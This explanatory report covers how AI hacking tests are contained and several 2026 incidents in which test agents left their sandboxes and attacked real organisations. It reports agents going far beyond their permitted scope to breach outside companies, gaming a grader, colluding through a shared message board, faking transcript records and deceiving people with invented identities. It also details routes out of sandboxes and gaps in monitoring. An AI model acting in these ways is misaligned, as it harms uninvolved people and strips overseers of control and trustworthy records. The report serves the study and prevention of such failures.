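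Downloadable (open-weight) models need an even harsher test, because users can also retrain them. In 2025 OpenAI trained its open-weight models further to see how dangerous somebody else could make them.

### The hazard of a model without safeguards

A model with reduced safeguards is itself a hazard. A thief or dishonest employee who obtained one would have a skilled hacking assistant that rarely or never refused. Testers must also worry about what the model does on its own, because some safeguards restrain actions nobody asked for.

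OpenAI later measured part of this effect by comparing models in a typical research set-up with the same models running under the instructions and software of its public products. In preliminary experiments, the public set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack computers outside the task by a factor of more than 100. The comparison concerns instructions and surrounding software, so it doesn't show what the filters contribute. But it suggests that testers who remove a product's ordinary restraints to get a fair measurement may also make the model much more likely to act outside the task.

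Developers limit this hazard partly by restricting who can use such models. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that switch off filters for approved security researchers. AISI can also have the filters switched off because the companies treat it as a trusted testing partner. A developer can also run the test itself and give outsiders the results, as Anthropic did for two of the models in the ExploitGym study.

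Having the developer test its own model makes the results somewhat less independent. For most models in the study, two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, decided whether an attack had used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements. Anthropic's tests used only the Anthropic judge. In a check against human experts, that judge was wrong in 2 of 58 cases, both times by accepting an attack that should not have counted. The error is small, and giving more people access to Mythos Preview without its filters would probably have been worse.

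Access restrictions limit who can start a test, but they don't control the model once the test is running. A test without safeguards therefore depends almost entirely on the sandbox to contain the model.

### Whether to allow internet access

Before the summer of 2026, testers differed on whether to connect hacking tests to the internet. Most of Anthropic's tests were meant to be offline, and the company told the model so. OpenAI's rules varied by task. AISI normally allowed internet access, and its *Incident Report* describes allowing access and switching off the filters as common practice among testers of advanced models.

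The argument for giving a model internet access during tests is that human attackers use it to read documentation, look up known flaws and download tools as they need them. A model tested without it may fail a task that it could complete in real life, and a developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. AISI wanted its tests to match the conditions of a capable human attacker and to let models download what they needed. Supplying everything in advance is difficult because, as AISI had noted in its toolkit, it is hard to predict which tools a model will need.

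One reason to seal a test is that a connected model can harm outsiders, and shutting down the sandbox afterwards does not undo the damage. Another is that internet access can spoil the measurement. ExploitGym uses flaws from public databases, some of which came with a published attack. A model with a search engine could look up an answer, so the test would measure its ability to search. Wang, Schiller and colleagues give both security and this kind of cheating as reasons for their network limits. Such cheating is less of a problem on a cyber range that testers have built themselves, as long as nobody has published the solution.

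There were several options between a complete seal and an open connection.

| Connection | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most of Anthropic's hacking tests, as intended | The model may lack a tool it needs |
| Internal package service | Some OpenAI tests | The service has its own connection to the outside |
| Short list of approved sites | ExploitGym | Testers must trust every site on the list |
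| Web pages through a controlled service | Some OpenAI training and tests | The model may find the answers online |
| Open internet | AISI's cyber ranges | The model can act on real people and systems |

Realism seems to be a weaker argument for a live internet connection than it first appears. Attackers use the internet to get information and software, and testers can supply much of both without one. The original tests on The Last Ones, for example, gave models a standard collection of hacking tools. A live connection also lets the model act on outside systems, which it doesn't need to do when the target is a simulated company. Realism is a better argument for letting models read and download than for letting them send messages or create accounts.

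The choice also depends on how capable the model is. Internet access posed little danger when models could barely complete beginners' exercises, and testers might have learned very little from a sealed test. AISI judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

### How a shared service can undo the seal

A sandbox can appear sealed and still have a way out. Such a sandbox is like an office whose telephones reach only the front desk, where a receptionist orders supplies from outside. Nobody in the office can call a stranger directly, but anyone who can persuade the receptionist to pass on a message can still reach one.

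OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a package service that had one so it could download packages. A model that could make the service request something other than a package could reach the internet through it, even while every restriction on the model's own machine worked as designed. A check that tried to open an outside website from the sandbox would have failed to connect, and testers might have taken this as proof of isolation. Models did find such a route in 2026, and OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when a sandbox can reach shared services that provide an indirect path.

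A shared service can also connect the sandboxes to one another. Testers treat each run as a separate attempt, so that a score reflects what one copy of the model can do alone. But if a model can leave a file on a service that other runs use, another copy can read it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that models used the package service as a message board. A run that starts with another run's discoveries is no longer a separate attempt, and the copies together may do things that none of them could do alone.

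The program that checks destinations in ExploitGym also sits between the sandbox and the internet. Its job is simpler than a package service's, since it only has to compare an address with a list. A package service stores files, manages accounts and fetches new material, and each of these functions may contain a flaw its makers haven't noticed.

Hacking tests measure how well a model can find such flaws, so testers have to build a sandbox strong enough to hold the model before they know how good it is at breaking into things. If they base the design on what the previous model could do, the sandbox may fail if the new model is much better.

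## How hacking tests reached real systems in 2026

Between January and July 2026, models in hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted against people and companies that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox with no direct internet connection. Anthropic's models used a connection that the company didn't know was open, and AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. The three organisations agree on many of the causes, but how far the models were at fault is still disputed.

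### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran the ExploitGym hacking test with its models' filters off. It launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that each work on a task with their own tools), and many ran for several days. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later visited OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was told to use one particular flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure.

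About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual safeguards.

The behaviour behind the attack began in May, during training. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service that the sandboxes shared, asking for the file. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The table shows what followed.

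| Date | What the agents did | What happened in response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the service | An alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that they need not stop it |
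| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | No alarm |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

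When testing resumed on 7 July, the people in charge of incident response at OpenAI did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They had dealt with the flaw they knew about, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the new message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon took part.

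The attack began with an attempt to cheat. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without hacking their targets. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI was not using that check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags, but hundreds of them spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate.

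OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motives slightly differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, and they found interest in the grader in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' past attempts in 89. Most participants were apparently looking for both, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

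The agents used login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

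Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

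METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about the attack, but it was tightly limited. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

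OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the investigators looked at only about a week of events. They did not examine the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note.

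Some of the transcripts were unreliable. The agents had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they ran, and at least 96 transcripts contained faked results. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the conclusions about motive, because METR estimates that it had records of slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

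### Claude models in a contractor's test environment

Anthropic's four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges that a contractor, Irregular, built around fictional companies. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The incidents involved seven runs, each with a single copy of Claude working alone for 10 to 34 hours.

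The earliest incident was in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit, but the command didn't work, and seven further attempts failed. It then found another organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. It stopped when its budget ran out.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the seven runs. In each, it failed to get the flag from its fictional target and then found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. Anthropic at first considered this the incident with the most serious impact.

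Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. To open an account, the model looked for a phone number, and for money to pay for one, before finding another way. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials in the process, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's database.

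The fourth incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working. The model searched about 9,000 other addresses and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It eventually identified the company as real, labelled it out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic discovered all this only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted it to check its own tests. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

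### AISI's open connection

To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. AISI stresses that none of these agents escaped from the sandbox or attacked its own systems.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

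The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had lasted about three days. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert, not on a technical barrier.

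The results seem to differ sharply between models. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single GPT-5.6 Sol run and the other 17 to Mythos 5, which leaves Mythos 5 with the other nine out-of-scope runs. Mythos 5 therefore went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If every run were independent, a gap this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

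But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. AISI also says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

The nine runs may show how readily Mythos 5 joins in once another copy has started, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would start on its own. The 2% figure is therefore too strong, and nobody can correct it without knowing which runs influenced which. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not make 700 independent decisions either, since they were reading the same message board.

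AISI's and Anthropic's rates also aren't comparable. AISI's rate was 10 runs in 122, or about one in 12, while Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's total included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI's runs all had internet access and involved a difficult task.

Meta and Google have also confirmed similar events. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

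### What the incidents had in common

The table compares the conditions in the three main cases.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, apart from an indirect route through a shared service | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Use only one specified flaw | No internet access; no limits on where to look | No rule against using the internet to act on outsiders or deceive them |
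| Obstacle | Many tasks that no model had solved | Targets that disappeared or did not yield the flag | A hard task, and faulty instructions in some runs |
| Warnings beforehand | Several, from May onwards | None noticed | None noticed |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic, weeks or months later | AISI, after about three days |

The most consistent factor is a task that the model could not complete in the intended way. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Time spent working may explain part of this difference, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

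Some of these attacks might never have happened if the models had had a working way to give up. When researchers replayed the run of Anthropic's research model with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to quit eight times without that instruction.

Impossible tasks only partly explain why agents went out of scope. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also went out of scope when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

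Persistence made these obstacles more dangerous. A model that gives up after an hour does little harm, but OpenAI had trained its research model to keep going and then given it far more time than the public versions get. Training had also sometimes rewarded persistence that led to cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. It got full marks, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating and attempts to break into the surrounding systems both became more common during the training that led to the research model.

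The false statement that there was no internet explains only part of what happened. It gave Mythos 5 and the research model a reason to treat real websites as part of a simulation. But Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, and the Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings as simulated. At AISI, Mythos 5 went out of scope even though the internet access was deliberate.

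Clear limits would have helped, though probably not enough on their own. In July Anthropic thought that Claude would probably not have gone online if its instructions had explained what was in scope. Later it tested a reminder by inserting one into Mythos 5's transcript shortly before a harmful action. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it had taken three turns since. A rule at the start might work better, because the model would read it before committing to a plan. But OpenAI's agents had such a rule, and many discussed it at length while breaking it.

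OpenAI is the only one of the three known to have had clear warnings. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier. Hacking tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity, which makes a real problem easier to dismiss. That might excuse the 27 June decision, but it is a weaker excuse for restarting the tests two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over a shared service.

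### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The company had told its models that they were offline but had put them online by mistake, so they had some reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it was then discussing, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

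Anthropic changed its mind in September. It now thought it had relied too much on what Claude *said* it believed, and that the transcripts showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before, but its tests before release had not shown that they could become this serious.

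Some outside commentators put more weight on OpenAI's conduct than on the model's. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, emphasises the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this view, a hacking test is dangerous by design, and the tester, rather than the model, is to blame if it isn't contained.

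This view is right about prevention. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Testers can also fix containment this month, while nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will behave well.

But containment cannot explain why models with the same access behaved differently. At AISI, no barrier failed and every model could reach the internet, yet 112 of the 122 runs stayed within the task. Internet access made the harmful actions possible, but it did not cause the model to invent false identities.

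The agents at OpenAI are an even harder case for the purely operational view, because they knew what was real. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, but that their ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access, and the agent that proposed it complied. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

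OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. It also described the incident as an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once: impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits the behaviour behind the attack less well, which OpenAI had traced back to training in May.

### Replaying the incidents

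Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from *resampling*. Researchers return to a point in a saved transcript, change something the model has read, and let the model continue from there many times. If its behavior changes, the information they changed probably matters to its decision, whatever reasons the model gives. The table shows the main results.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
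| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted outside the sandbox in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% it looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | None | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
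| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The three models seem to have gone wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but treated its own actions as permitted, so more proof that the company was real made no difference. When researchers asked who had granted permission, it always answered that nobody had. That question alone would probably have been enough to correct the mistake, but the model almost never raised it unprompted.

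The research model looks less responsible now than it did in July. It did stop by itself, but it usually carried on in replays that started from the point where it had recognised the real company. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten further actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

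Mythos 5 worries Anthropic most, because it kept acting the same way even when stronger evidence changed what it said. Anthropic showed each result from the original run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without any context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% during the incident.

This second comparison exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had not read the instruction saying that there was no internet, and a sensible person who had read it would also discount some signs that the systems were real. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model had mentioned the subject only when it came up. When Anthropic looked only at the period in which the research model was actively considering the question, the gap was much smaller (66% against 31%).

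The resampling results are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real companies. The plain statement stopped it from continuing as planned, which suggests that it would not knowingly have done the same thing to a real target. More likely, it had some doubt but didn't let that doubt affect its plan. When researchers paused it early in the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never said so.

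Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity for signs of unstated doubt about their own output. It found some, but describes the evidence as weak and open to innocent explanations.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The edited transcripts do not perfectly reproduce the original situation, and another model often had to make up the outside systems' responses. The replays also started partway through a run, so some of the misbehaviour may have continued a pattern already in the transcript. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

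### Testing newer models in a simulation

Anthropic built new simulated challenges and ran them from the beginning, so that models would not start halfway through another model's bad behaviour. In one, the only solution was outside the stated scope, on what looked like the real internet. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

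The newer models also did better overall in the replays, but Opus 5 went ahead almost every time at the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training. It suspects newer training exercises account for the improvement, because adding more exercises that teach good behaviour reduced the bias in a separate test.

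Mythos 5 may be unusually bad in this respect, as Anthropic suggests. AISI's results, in which it took 17 of the 19 actions, are consistent with this. But 30% is a high rate for an action that could harm strangers. Because the challenge was deliberately extreme, neither figure predicts how often a model would do this in an ordinary test.

Anthropic's main reservation is that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this test, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, in which case the 30% figure is too high. But Mythos 5 also kept saying it was in a simulation while it was breaking into a real company's database, so such a statement is not very reassuring by itself.

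## Checking a test beforehand, monitoring it and responding to failures

Testers cannot yet rely on any model to stay within the limits of a test. After its own incident, AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model complying with it. All three organisations had published changes to how they test within six weeks of OpenAI's announcement in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out the most detailed rules. They apply to organisations that use their own set-ups to test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic says it follows them too. Anthropic thinks hacking tests need special rules because they reward models for persisting and working around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

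| Step | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by default | Only if the team can justify it | Stronger barriers around high-risk work |
| The seal | Checked before every evaluation | Limits set in advance on what a model could do outside the task | Continuous simulated attacks on its own isolation |
| The task | Solvable in principle | Solvable by the intended route | Models trained to stop if a task is broken |
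| Scope | An instruction in every prompt | — | — |
| Live monitoring | Reasoning, actions and network activity | Being introduced | Reasoning, in all tool-using tests of its stronger models |
| Alarm | The run ends and a person hears of it | The monitor flags or blocks the action | Staff must pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false |

### Before the run

The default of no internet access addresses the cause of AISI's incident, which was an open connection that the institute had deliberately allowed. Under Anthropic's rules, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. If a test of an unreleased Claude model needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they could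 reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope.

That default would not have prevented Anthropic's own incidents, because the company believed its tests were offline. The rules therefore also require testers to verify the configuration before each evaluation. This check would probably have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular.

OpenAI's failure was harder to catch because its sandboxes had no direct internet connection and the way out was through a shared service. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the test, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. Because this trial is itself risky, a person must supervise it closely, there must be no internet connection, and the sandbox should ideally sit inside a second one. The model has instructions to stop and report if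 it succeeds.

A sandbox that passes such a trial may still fail later. Suppose a model would escape in one run out of 1,000. A hundred trial runs would miss the weakness about 90% of the time, but an evaluation with 10,000 runs would produce about ten escapes. Anthropic recommends long trials for this reason. OpenAI had also tested and validated its sandbox, but its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

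AI developers, like contractors, make mistakes with sandboxes. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to harm outside the sandbox.

Because unsolvable tasks played a part in the incidents, Anthropic and AISI now check that tasks can be solved. Confirming that a target machine is switched on is easy, but it is much harder to confirm that a task like those in ExploitGym is possible, because some of them have no known solution. If testers dropped all such tasks, they would lose some of the best ones for measuring a model that is better at hacking than they are. OpenAI is instead training its model by rewarding it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

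The prompt must then state which targets and actions are permitted and where the network boundaries lie. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody misconfigures the network, as happened at Anthropic, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies. AISI had left out any instruction against deceiving or attacking outsiders because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

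This is the cheapest of the rules and probably the weakest, since OpenAI's agents broke theirs.

### During the run

None of the three organisations had a monitor that could have stopped the runs in question. AISI had only general security monitoring. OpenAI had monitors reading its models' reasoning during much of their training and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

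Anthropic now requires continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, either by another model or by fixed rules. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise so that it can distinguish the attack the testers asked for from one on a stranger's computer. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person. In Anthropic's internal tests, a monitor that detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access also blocks the action before it takes effect.

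OpenAI's new plan has clearer rules on when staff who receive an alarm should escalate it, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before the new plan, an on-call team let a suspicious run continue.

A thirty-minute delay would have been short enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took hours to extend their access. It might have been too long for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which 15 outside systems installed in about an hour. Blocking an action before it happens is safer. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

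### How the monitors did on the real incidents

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The percentages in the table are shares of the model's actions.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor that blocks escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Filters from public models | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
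| Live check from Anthropic's coding product | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Missed; about 1% flagged | Caught; about 50% flagged | Caught |

The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worries Anthropic most. This matters because developers rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. Anthropic is making the offline monitor more robust and, in the meantime, is running another monitor for this type of incident.

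The public filters did well, but testers can't use them because the filters would have ended the test almost as soon as it began. The instructions for the exercise were enough to trigger them, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet.

The live monitors did well, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch, so they may do worse on the next incident if it looks different. Similarly, OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitors. The offline monitor's failure is better evidence of how monitors perform without hindsight, because that monitor was already meant to catch unusually reckless actions.

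Outsiders have also tested monitors by attacking them. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found weaknesses. METR now argues that developers should protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as their most important security systems, because some models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

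False alarms are another difficulty. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, distinguishes between recognising bad behaviour in one transcript and raising a useful alarm across millions of them. His general point is right, but he was writing before OpenAI's full report, and his statement that its monitoring had failed to detect the agents needs correcting because the reasoning monitors were not running on those tests.

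When bad runs are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006. A monitor that caught all six but also flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms, and only one alarm in 236 would be real. Long runs make this worse if the monitor judges each action separately. The Mythos 5 run had almost 1,900 actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 85% of harmless runs of that length.

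People who see too many false alarms start dismissing real ones. This happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes treated correct warnings about a faulty training exercise as false alarms, and the exercise stayed in use longer than it should have.

### Reviewing runs afterwards

Checking a sample of transcripts after a test takes little work, but it is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would contain about 1,410 runs. Each bad run would have a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all six bad runs is about 94% (0.99⁶).

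| Share of runs in the sample | Runs to read | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including the Mythos 5 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 10% |
| 40% | 56,402 | 95% | 40% |
| 100% | 141,006 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters because four of the six runs were attempts by Opus 4.7 at the same exercise. A reviewer who found a bad run would most likely have found one of those and learned nothing about Mythos 5. The figures also assume that the reviewer would recognise a bad run when reading it.

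Reading the longest runs first would probably have been a much more efficient way to find Anthropic's incidents than choosing runs at random, because the incidents occurred in very long runs. But we know this only in hindsight, and the next problem might occur in a short run.

The alternative is to search everything with a quick test and then closely review whatever it flags. Anthropic did this in its wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each.

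The search found no further incident as serious, which is much stronger evidence than a sample could give. But its designers already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again is only a modest test of the search. It also looked for only one kind of problem, and a Claude model did most of the judging. AISI is auditing its own past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

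### Stopping the runs and telling the people affected

When AISI's alarm went off, the team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. The team ended every run and isolated the machines, and the institute cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, as soon as it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and one day before it knew what Claude had done there. Stopping first was right, because a delay may harm someone else much more than an unnecessary pause of a few days would harm the tester.

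Pauses can still seriously disrupt a developer's work. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models until the new rules were ready, and it stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the research model behind most of the attack, and the company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations it then knew about on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the delay in informing victims was mainly due to slow detection.

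Testers can also notify companies whose services the model used. AISI informed GitHub, the code-sharing site where its agents had been active, before publishing its report. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to tell the users the agents had dealt with. AISI has also contacted other affected parties.

Victims may want more than a notification. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report a month later.

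### Independent investigation

Organisations that investigate their own failures choose what to examine, and Anthropic's change of mind about its incidents shows how much a first account can miss. Anthropic has offered METR better terms for reviewing its incidents than METR had at OpenAI, where it spent six days on site. The initial agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but in August the two were still settling the scope.

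METR does not appear to have published its results on Anthropic yet, since its list of publications on 23 November included no findings about the incidents. Eight weeks from the September announcement would have been early November, so METR may have needed an extension or may still have been writing.

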